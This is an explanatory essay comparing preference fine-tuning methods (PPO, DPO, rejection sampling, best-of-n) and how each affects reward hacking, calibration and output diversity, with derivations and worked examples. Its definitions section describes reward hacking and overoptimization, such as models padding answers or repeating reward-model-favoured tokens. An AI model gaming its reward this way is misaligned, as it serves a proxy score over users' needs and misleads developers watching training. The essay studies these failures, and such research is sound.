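# Does the optimizer matter in preference fine-tuning of language models?

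## The training methods and what could differ between them

Preference fine-tuning uses judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better to change which responses a language model tends to produce. People or other AI models supply the judgments. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, and usually after some training to imitate good example answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

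Developers can use preference judgments to change a model's behaviour in several ways. Some methods repeatedly sample answers from the model and reward the good ones. Others train on a fixed set of comparisons without sampling. A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and pick the best of several answers. It is an open question how much these differences affect the finished model, including how far it exploits flaws in its training signal, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and how varied its answers are. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, holds that data often matter far more than algorithms, but also reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better than the simpler alternatives. These claims are compatible, but checking either one requires working out how much of the gap between two models comes from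 the algorithm, which is difficult.

"Optimizer" here means the whole method that turns preferences into behaviour, not the routine that updates a network's weights (such as AdamW), which is what engineers more often mean by the word.

### Preferences, rewards and the shared objective

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Every two responses in a ranking make one preference pair, so a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of the labels could have been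 reversed if a different contractor had done the ranking.

OpenAI then trained a reward model on the pairs. A reward model is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, a score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of pairwise contests, connects scores to preferences:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

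The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the labels people gave. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted only about 72% of the choices of labelers whose data was used in training, and about 70% for other labelers. The formula also assumes that quality lies on one scale, so it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

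With a reward model in hand, the goal is to find a policy π (the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses) that scores well without straying too far from a reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), measured in nats. A KL of 10 nats means that a typical response is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Over a response of 200 tokens, this comes to about 5% per token. The measure is asymmetric and, as Lambert explains, heavily penalizes responses that the reference model would almost never have produced.

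The larger the weight β on the KL penalty, the closer the policy stays to the reference model. OpenAI added the penalty to limit overoptimization of the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, gives a fuller justification. A reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without the constraint the policy may lose diversity and collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The KL term can therefore affect two of the behaviours in dispute, whichever method a developer picks.

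### How each method works

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is older than its use on language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model, it runs as a loop:

1. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The training code subtracts, token by token, β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model.
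3. A value function, a further network, predicts at each token what the eventual reward will be. The advantage A is the amount by which the outcome beat that prediction.
4. The policy's weights change so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within a limit.
5. The code throws the batch away, and the updated policy generates a new one.

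The limit in step 4 is what sets PPO apart from plainer reinforcement learning. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function holds ρ inside the interval. With ε at 0.2, a token that worked out well gets no further push once it is 20% more likely than when the policy produced it. Clipping and β are easy to confuse. Clipping restrains each update relative to the policy of a moment ago, while β restrains the policy relative to the SFT model where it began. A long run can take thousands of small clipped steps and still end up a long way from home.

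A PPO run also includes many components not implied by the name. OpenAI initialized its value function from the reward model's weights, and the objective for the models it called InstructGPT had an extra term that kept them good at predicting ordinary pretraining text. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

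DPO, or direct preference optimization, does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling. The objective above has an exact solution for any given reward, and rearranging that solution lets the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward. What remains is an ordinary loss on preference pairs. With y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

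Each log-ratio, multiplied by β, acts as an implicit reward. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the implied preference is 50% for every pair. Each step then raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The gap between the log-ratios has to reach 10 nats at a β of 0.1, or 100 nats at a β of 0.01, before the policy implies a 73% preference for y⁺, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

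The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of y⁺ and y⁻. Raising y⁺ by 5 nats and lowering y⁻ by 5 gives the same loss as lowering y⁺ by 5 and y⁻ by 15. In the second case, both responses become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to text that appears in neither. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers both, and that nobody is sure how this generalizes.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys the main variants of DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error that pulls the gap between the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed target, 1/(2β), so widening the gap beyond that target raises the loss. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses labelled "good" or "bad" instead of pairs, using an asymmetric loss modelled on human loss aversion. Simple preference optimization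 (SimPO) removes the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token as its reward, and requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also removes the reference model, and combines SFT with preference training by adding a term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses.

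Rejection sampling is cruder and very common. The starting model generates several responses to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful implementations, according to Lambert), a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the starting model on the best ones with the same loss as in SFT. The developer can select the top response for each prompt, which keeps every prompt in the training set, or the highest-scoring responses overall. The second method can drop some prompts and use others several times, favoring prompts on which the reward model tends to give high scores.

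Best-of-n samples n responses to each user prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. Generating each answer takes n times as much computation. The method still counts as an optimizer in the sense used here, because the responses users see follow a different distribution from the model's own, and that distribution has a KL divergence from the reference model like any other.

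### The behaviours in question

Reward hacking is gaining reward through behaviour that the people who set the reward did not want. Lambert gives the examples of wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well but help nobody, and rare tokens that a model repeats because a quirk of the reward model favours them. Reward hacking matters for alignment because it is a small, observable case of a system optimizing a measure at the expense of the measure's purpose.

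The proxy reward is the learned score that the method optimizes, and the gold reward is whatever "true" score the researchers use to judge the result. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. A developer who watches only the proxy sees a healthy training run while the model gets worse. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, where performance on one task fails to carry over to fresh examples, because an overoptimized policy earns higher proxy rewards on new prompts too. It also differs from reward hacking because it describes the course of a whole training run, and a model can hack its reward in some respects while its overall quality is still improving.

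Both ideas must be broadened somewhat to apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. But DPO has an implicit reward, and training can exploit any regularity in the labels in the same way. If labelers picked the longer answer more often than its content deserved, a model trained with DPO can learn to write long answers, just as one trained with PPO can.

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each:

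ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 90% confident and gets 45 (75%) right, a gap of 15 points. On the other 40 it is 60% confident and gets 24 (60%) right, so there is no gap. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The confidence can be the probability the model assigns to its answer or a figure it states in words, and the two can differ. A low ECE doesn't prove that a model is useful, since one that is 60% confident about everything and right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero. Calibration matters for alignment because people need to know which of a model's answers to rely on, especially when they can't check the answers themselves.

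Output diversity is how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary. Researchers measure it by the variety of word sequences, differences in meaning, or the entropy of the model's distribution, and a model can score high on one measure and low on another. Mode collapse is a severe loss of diversity, in which most samples are variations on a few responses. Diversity matters because a widely used model that lacks it can narrow the range of ideas and viewpoints its users encounter, even when each answer is fine on its own.

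### Four things that change at once

Suppose a lab tunes the same SFT model twice. One run uses PPO against a reward model trained on human comparisons, and ends at a KL divergence of 30 nats from the reference model. The other uses DPO on a public dataset of comparisons, with responses from various other models and labels from a strong AI model, and ends at 3 nats. The PPO model pads its answers, sounds more confident than it should, and writes nearly the same poem every time. The DPO model has these problems to a lesser degree. PPO may not be the cause of the extra reward hacking, overconfidence and mode collapse, because the runs also differ in their preference data and in how far they moved from the reference model.

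But the two runs differ in the loss function, in who wrote the training responses, in the preference data and reward model, and in the distance moved from the reference model. Any of the four could account for the result. The usual settings of each method show how tightly they travel together:

| Method | Loss function | Source of training responses | Preference signal | What limits the distance |
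|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipped policy gradient | The current policy | A reward model | β, clipping, length of training |
| DPO | Log-sigmoid on pairs | A fixed set, often from other models | The labels themselves | β, learning rate, length of training |
| Rejection sampling | Imitation of the winners | The starting model | A reward model | Samples per prompt, amount of fine-tuning |
| Best-of-n | None | None | A reward model | n |

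Most of these pairings are conventions. Neither DPO's loss nor IPO's requires a fixed dataset. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces "Online IPO", which keeps the squared loss and changes only the source of the pairs. The current policy generates both responses, and a trained preference model labels them. Offline data also vary between training runs described as DPO. By Lambert's account, the makers of the open model Tülu 3 mixed in responses from the model they were tuning, while the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

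PPO is only partly online. The policy generates fresh responses, but the reward model was trained on comparisons collected earlier, and in OpenAI's case most of the responses compared came from SFT models. Once the policy writes in ways those models never did, the reward model's scores are extrapolations. This is a problem of coverage, which is the degree to which the preference data include the kinds of response the tuned policy may produce. Poor coverage can hurt both PPO and DPO, but in different ways.

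Distance from the reference model is the easiest thing to get wrong in a comparison, because the same β does not guarantee the same distance. Lambert describes DPO as stepping towards the exact solution that β defines. That holds for the ideal optimum, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that the constraint binds only there and does not hold the policy back during training. Calandriello and colleagues add that the minimiser of DPO's loss on a finite dataset need not stay close to the reference model. The formula is consistent with this, since for a single pair with a single label, widening the gap between the two responses always lowers the loss. In practice, much of the limit on how far the policy moves comes from the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Setting β to 0.1 in both runs therefore would not ensure that the policies move equally far. Checking that requires measuring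 the KL divergence of the finished models from the reference, and even two policies that have each moved 10 nats can have moved in quite different directions.

Raheja and Pochhi divide the methods along three axes: the preference model, the form of regularization, and whether the data is online or offline. These axes work well for classifying algorithms but leave out too much to explain why two trained models differ. Two runs can match on all three axes and still have reward models of very different quality, or stop at very different distances from the starting model.

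In the example, the lab could test the explanations one at a time. If an early checkpoint of the PPO run, saved at 3 nats, doesn't pad its responses, then distance was probably the cause. If the DPO model starts to pad once PPO's reward model relabels its dataset, the reward model may be the cause. Running DPO on fresh pairs from the current policy tests whether the source of the responses matters. Only a difference that remains when all three are matched can be attributed to the loss function.

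The separate effects may not simply add together. For example, fresh responses may matter little at 3 nats, where an old dataset still resembles the policy's output, but a great deal at 30. A reasonable objection to matching everything is that if PPO runs do tend to go further in ordinary use, a developer who adopts PPO gets the extra distance too, and may not care that the loss function didn't cause it. The same pair of models can therefore give one answer about what the loss does, other things equal, and another about what people get when they use the method as they normally would.

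## Theory: when the methods should produce the same model

PPO and DPO are very different procedures, but developers use both to approximate the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. Under ideal conditions, both reach it exactly and best-of-n comes close. So when two trained models differ, either the runs had different data, reward models or values of β, or one of the ideal conditions failed. The proofs are useful mainly because they make those conditions explicit.

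### The shared optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is then a sum over all possible responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now consider the policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. Putting that in place of r(y) in the objective leaves

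J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so π* is the only maximum. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove the same result in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* for a variant in which the developer caps the KL divergence instead of penalizing it.

The formula divides the reward by β, which amplifies small differences. If β is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 over another response multiplies a response's relative odds by e^5, or about 148. A response that the reference model never produces stays at zero probability, however high its reward.

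### From the optimum to DPO

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. DPO gets around this. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses to a prompt share the same Z, so the log Z terms cancel:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ) − β · log( π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) ) )

Replace π* with the policy in training, ask for the policy that makes the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss. For this to lead to the same π* that PPO aims at, five things have to hold:

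- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some reward.
- The reference model gives every relevant response a positive probability. Otherwise the ratio π/π_ref has a zero underneath.
- The network can represent π*.
- Training finds the lowest possible loss.
- The data determine the reward of every response the policy might give, including responses that aren't in the dataset.

The Bradley–Terry assumption can't explain a difference between the two methods, because PPO's reward model normally relies on it too. The main problem is the assumption about the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call the equivalence of the two methods "folklore" that requires the implicit reward to be correct for every prompt and response, but supervised learning can guarantee at best a small average error on data like its training data.

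### What a reward model can and cannot add

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then optimizing against it with PPO has no advantage over training directly on the preference data.

The main condition is that reward models and policies are equally expressive. Any policy defines a reward for each response, which is the log of the probability the policy gives it. Reward models and policies are equally expressive if the reward models can represent all the rewards that policies define this way, and no others. This is plausible because developers usually build both from the same network.

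The simplest theorem leaves out the reference model, sets β to 1 and rewards the policy for keeping its entropy high. The proof starts by fitting a reward model to the labels by maximum likelihood. Because the reward and policy classes match, the best-fitting reward is log π̂ for some policy π̂, which is also the policy that direct training on the labels would pick. With no reference model, the optimum of reinforcement learning on this reward is proportional to exp(log π̂), which is π̂. This holds whatever the size or quality of the dataset, so a small, lopsided set of labels leads both methods to the same bad policy.

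A further theorem adds back the reference model and compares reinforcement learning with DPO. The optimum is the product of π_ref and π̂, rescaled to sum to one. A network that can represent each factor may not be able to represent their product, so Swamy and colleagues have to assume that the network can represent the ideal policies. Under that assumption, the two methods again produce the same model.

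A more general argument rests on the data-processing inequality from information theory, which says that a quantity that depends on the world only through a dataset can't carry more information about the world than the dataset does. In PPO, people's preferences determine the labels, the labels determine the reward model, and the reward model scores the policy's fresh responses. However many of these scores there are, they contain no information about human preferences that the original labels didn't. Swamy and colleagues point out that someone who had the reward model could in principle compute the best policy by dynamic programming, without sampling from the current policy.

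This argument is correct, but it covers less than it seems to. It doesn't apply if people label the fresh responses, or if the reward model had extra training data or started from a stronger pretrained model than the policy did. In those cases new information does come in, and a PPO run may beat DPO because of it. The inequality also measures information and ignores the effort of using it. Swamy and colleagues compare the fresh samples to extra digits in a Sudoku: the starting digits already fix the solution, yet filling in a few more makes it easier to find. (They tested this idea and found little support for it in their own setting.)

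### Where best-of-n fits

Best-of-n, too, reweights the reference model. For each response, let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. A random response from the reference model has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has the largest of n such values, and the density of that maximum is n·u^(n−1). Therefore

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · n · u(y)^(n−1)

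Like π*, this is the reference probability times something that increases with the score. The KL divergence is the average of log( n·u^(n−1) ) over the responses that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The win rate of best-of-n is the probability that its output outscores one fresh sample from the reference model. Among n + 1 independent samples, each is equally likely to score highest, and best-of-n chooses from n of them, so its win rate is n/(n + 1). For n = 16, the KL divergence is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats, and the win rate is 16/17, or about 94%.

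Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the highest win rate any policy can have at a given KL divergence. A policy's win rate is its average u, so this is the shared objective with u as the reward, and the solution weights each response by exp(c·u) for a constant c. At 1.84 nats, c is about 17 and the highest possible win rate is 94.13%, compared with 94.12% for best-of-16. The gap is widest at n = 2, where the optimum is about 67.6% and best-of-2 gets 66.7%. The win rates are so close because best-of-n weights each response by u^(n−1), which is nearly exponential in u for responses near the top, where log u is nearly u − 1.

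The theory also applies to rejection sampling, at least when the developer keeps the top response for each prompt. Gui and colleagues note that with unlimited data, imitating best-of-n samples exactly reproduces the best-of-n distribution. With the data they had, plain imitation improved the model only slightly.

#### Corrections to the formulas

Both formulas assume that the reference model practically never gives the same response twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show that in general the formulas are only upper bounds. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and "yes" scores higher. Best-of-16 then nearly always returns "yes". The true KL divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the win rate is 75%, counting ties as half a win. The formulas give 1.84 nats and 94%. They work well when n times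 the probability of the returned response is far below one. That usually holds for an essay but fails for "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the KL formula quite inaccurate even at an n of about 20. Studies that use this formula to plot reward against KL therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

#### Close is not identical

Win rate and best-of-n both depend only on how responses rank. Doubling every score doesn't change best-of-n, but it moves PPO's optimum towards high-scoring responses, just as halving β would. Gui and colleagues therefore describe best-of-n, in the final version of their paper, as essentially the reinforcement learning policy for a transformed reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that the match is exact for the original reward only if log u is a straight-line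 function of the score, with a slope that depends on n and β. Real reward models aren't guaranteed to meet this condition.

For long responses, best-of-n approaches the optimum for the original reward, at least in simple models. Yang and colleagues prove this for text in which tokens are independent of one another and rewards add up token by token. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to text in which each token depends on a limited window before it. In the extended version, the divergence between the two policies shrinks to zero per token, but the total can still be sizeable. The number of samples also has to grow exponentially with the length of the response.

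Because the number of samples needed grows exponentially, best-of-n stays close to the reference model in practice. With a thousand samples per prompt, it is only 5.9 nats away, and reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000. The DPO models that Song and colleagues trained to summarise Reddit posts ended up 45 to 69 nats away. Best-of-16 is only 1.8 nats from the reference, so comparing it with models like these means comparing methods at very different distances.

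Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference model can have nearly equal win rates and still behave visibly differently. Beirami and colleagues use a model with three possible responses, which have reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-2 changes these to 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19, while the policy with the highest win rate at the same KL divergence has roughly 0.12, 0.65 and 0.24. Their win rates are 62.6% and 63.2% respectively, and the KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.013 nats, yet best-of-2 gives the best response a fifth less often.

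All of these optimality results assume that the reward model's score measures what people want. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, drop this assumption and bound how much true reward best-of-n loses when it selects with an imperfect reward model. They recount a proof by Huang and colleagues that, for a fixed error in the reward model, best-of-n overoptimizes once n is large enough. Aminian and colleagues find that choosing randomly among the n samples, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be chosen, reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. PPO and best-of-n can therefore both come close to the optimum for a flawed reward model's scores and still produce responses people don't want.

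### A response that nobody compared

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of PPO and DPO not being equivalent. The example has three possible responses and a dataset of one pair, in which y₁ beat y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
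| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), because the reference probabilities are equal and cancel. The loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is positive, and it doesn't depend on how often the policy gives y₃. A policy that always gives y₁ therefore has the same zero loss as one that gives y₃ nine times out of ten and y₁ otherwise. Reinforcement learning can't end at the second policy, because π* multiplies y₃'s reference probability of zero by a finite factor. Xu and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

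This example differs from the result of Swamy and colleagues, who proved that the two sets of solutions are the same, because the reference model gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. Suppose that probability were 0.001 instead. The labels don't cover y₃, so the reward model's score for it is a guess. If that score is just 0.84 above the score for y₁, then at a β of 0.1 the optimal policy for reinforcement learning puts 0.9 on y₃ and 0.1 on y₁. A real language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so the example shows less of a gap between PPO and DPO than it first appears to. Both methods have to extrapolate to responses that nobody compared, and PPO does better only if its reward model scores those responses sensibly or the KL penalty is strong enough to limit the effect of its errors.

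The theorem also covers only which policies have the lowest loss, not which of them training will find. Xu and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of some responses that were not in the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO kept their probability low.

### How much the data must cover

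Song and colleagues object that this example implies an infinite gap in reward, because its label always comes out the same way, and that it puts no limit on how wrong DPO's implicit reward can be. In their own version, rewards are bounded and the implicit reward is almost perfect on everything the reference model produces, but DPO can still fail.

Suppose the ideal policy splits its probability 60–40 between two responses, the reference model never produces a third, and β is 0.1. If the implicit reward is 0.01 too low for each of the first two responses, their probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. The missing 9.5% must go to the third response, so an error of 0.01 makes the KL divergence infinite and the objective minus infinity.

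DPO is guaranteed to avoid this only under what Song and colleagues call global coverage, which requires that no possible policy make a response more than C times as probable as the reference model does. DPO's objective then falls short of the best possible value by an amount at most proportional to C·√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses. Without global coverage, neither DPO nor IPO has a guarantee.

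Reinforcement learning needs a weaker condition, provided that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The KL divergence of its optimum from the reference model then can't exceed 2R/β, so the constant C only has to be the largest probability ratio among policies within that distance. This local constant is never larger than the global one and may be far smaller. Song and colleagues use this to explain why online methods often do better, especially when the preference data aren't diverse.

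The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is hard to judge. Because a policy can give the same response every time, the global C must be at least one over the probability of the reference model's rarest response. For text, that number is astronomically large. The local constant can be enormous too, because KL divergence is an average and can stay low even when the ratios are extreme on a small part of the distribution. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-16 never makes a response more than 16 times as probable as before. Another policy with the same KL divergence, 1.84 nats, could give 5% of its probability to a response that has become more than 10^15 times as probable. If the reward model overrates that response, the modest KL figure won't reveal the problem. Earlier work showed that a deliberately pessimistic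 method, one that discounts rewards backed by little evidence, can succeed when the data cover only the best policy. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak for this.

The proof also assumes bounded scores for the reward model but not for DPO's implicit reward. Song and colleagues defend this because developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores and have no natural way to do the same to log(π/π_ref). That is fair, but it means that part of PPO's advantage comes from a bounded reward and from measuring KL on the policy's own responses. A developer can add the KL measurement to DPO. Song and colleagues' HyPO method does this by keeping the DPO loss on the old pairs and adding a KL penalty on fresh responses, with no new labels. On the Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats and the win rate, with GPT-4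 as judge, rose from 44% to 50.5%. HyPO still scored below published PPO results.

These coverage arguments treat responses as unrelated items, so data about one provide no information about another. Neural networks do generalise between responses, and this sometimes lets DPO work despite poor coverage. Song and colleagues describe a toy model in which the features of y₂ lie halfway between those of y₁ and y₃, and each response starts with a probability of one third. If the data only show y₂ beating y₃, training moves the policy along the line towards y₁. A moderate move changes the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Both responses in the data become less likely, while y₁, which was never compared, becomes more likely. This is what the developer wanted if y₁ is the best of the three but a failure if y₂ is, and the DPO loss is the same in both cases.

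### Assumptions that need experiments

Theory rules out one popular explanation for why PPO performs better, which is that sampling adds new information about human preferences. Sampling can't do this when the only labels come from the original dataset.

The theorem doesn't establish whether a given network, trained on a finite dataset for a finite time, behaves like the ideal one. Swamy and colleagues found that online training still did better when they matched the networks, the data and the loss, so some assumption in their theorem must fail in practice. They favor the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, and that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. Training a reward model then searches only simple rewards, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the chosen reward. They prove that this is equivalent to maximum likelihood over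 only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, again assuming that the network can represent the policies involved, whereas DPO has to search the full set of policies. If they are right, PPO does have an advantage, but it should shrink on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one.

Experiments are needed to determine whether judging responses is easier than generating them for a particular task, how inaccurate a reward model's scores become on responses unlike its training data, and which of the many policies with a near-perfect DPO loss gradient descent finds. Measuring how far a model has moved from its starting point also needs care. Gui and colleagues found DPO and IPO models whose responses had become nearly twice as long, yet this change barely affected the estimated KL divergence.

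## Theory: how the shared objective affects diversity and confidence

The policy π* that PPO and DPO both aim at can be much less varied and much more confident than the reference model, even if the reward model is accurate and training is perfect. Much of the later work on this uses the framing of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If a tuned model gives nearly the same answer every time, the target itself may be narrow, or the model may be a poor approximation of a varied target. A better training method helps only in the second case.

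### How a small preference becomes near-certainty

In the formula for π*, a reward gap between two responses multiplies their odds under the reference model by exp( gap / β ). Under Bradley–Terry, the gap is the logarithm of the preference odds. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, then

tuned odds = reference odds × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and 60% of people prefer the first, so the preference odds are 1.5. At β = 1, the tuned model gives the first answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.5, the odds are squared, to 2.25, and the model gives the first answer 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power, to about 58, and the share rises to 98%. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. They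 calculate that with an 80/20 preference split and β = 0.1, the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

The table shows how often the ideal tuned model gives the preferred answer, for three levels of agreement among labelers:

| | 51/49 | 60/40 | 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or DPO, β = 1 | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| PPO or DPO, β = 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 99% |
| PPO or DPO, β = 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
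| PPO or DPO, β = 0.01 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Best-of-16 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

If a model gives two answers equally often, best-of-16 returns the less preferred one only when all 16 samples are that answer, a chance of one in 65,536. It uses only the ranking, so a 51/49 preference has the same effect as a 90/10 one. Because best-of-16 doesn't change the model's weights, outputs can collapse onto one answer without gradient training.

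A question with only two possible answers is close to the worst case for best-of-n, though. If the reference model spreads its probability evenly over a large number of responses, the KL divergence equals the entropy lost. Best-of-16 then reduces entropy by about 1.84 nats, which makes 1,000 equally likely responses about as varied as 160. Best-of-n can therefore produce nearly the same answer every time to a yes-or-no question while still producing fairly varied essays.

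The values of β in the table are for rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale. A β of 0.1 can specify quite different targets in two PPO codebases that scale their rewards differently.

Whether the sharpening is bad depends on why the labelers disagreed, which can't be determined from the labels alone. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset with a 37% disagreement rate between raters, much of which researchers attribute to random error. If the 40% in a 60/40 split are mistakes, sharpening it to 98% works like a majority vote and removes them. If they reflect a real difference in taste or opinion, the tuned model has nearly dropped a large minority view.

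Losing diversity can also hurt problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. If the two approaches start out equally likely, a model trained at β = 0.1 has about a 24% chance of trying coordinates at least once in 16 attempts. At β = 1, it would almost certainly try them at least once.

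They also argue that tuning removes harmless variation, such as the choice between two synonyms when people have no strong preference. This holds only if people lean slightly one way. An exact 50/50 split leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, and with a 51/49 split, one word nearly disappears only once β falls to around 0.01.

### Counting the same evidence several times

The same multiplication inflates confidence. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to an answer, and the reward model scores that answer 1 higher than the only alternative. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a preference of only 73%, but at β = 0.25 it multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. This raises the odds from 2.3 to 127, and the answer's probability to 99%.

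Korbak and colleagues interpret the objective as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. At β = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e, which raises a probability of 70% to 86%. The problem is that at β = 0.25 the same evidence counts four times, as if four independent judges had reached the same verdict.

This makes the model overconfident unless the reward model is more reliable than its score gaps imply. Suppose the original model is right on 70% of such questions, and the reward model favors the correct answer 73% of the time, always by a gap of 1, with errors unrelated to the original model's. The tuned model's top answer is then right 73% of the time at either value of β. At β = 1, its average confidence is also 73%, and it is perfectly calibrated. At β = 0.25, its average confidence rises to 98% with no gain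 in accuracy, and its expected calibration error is about 0.25. A reward model that always favored the correct answer would justify nearly all of that confidence.

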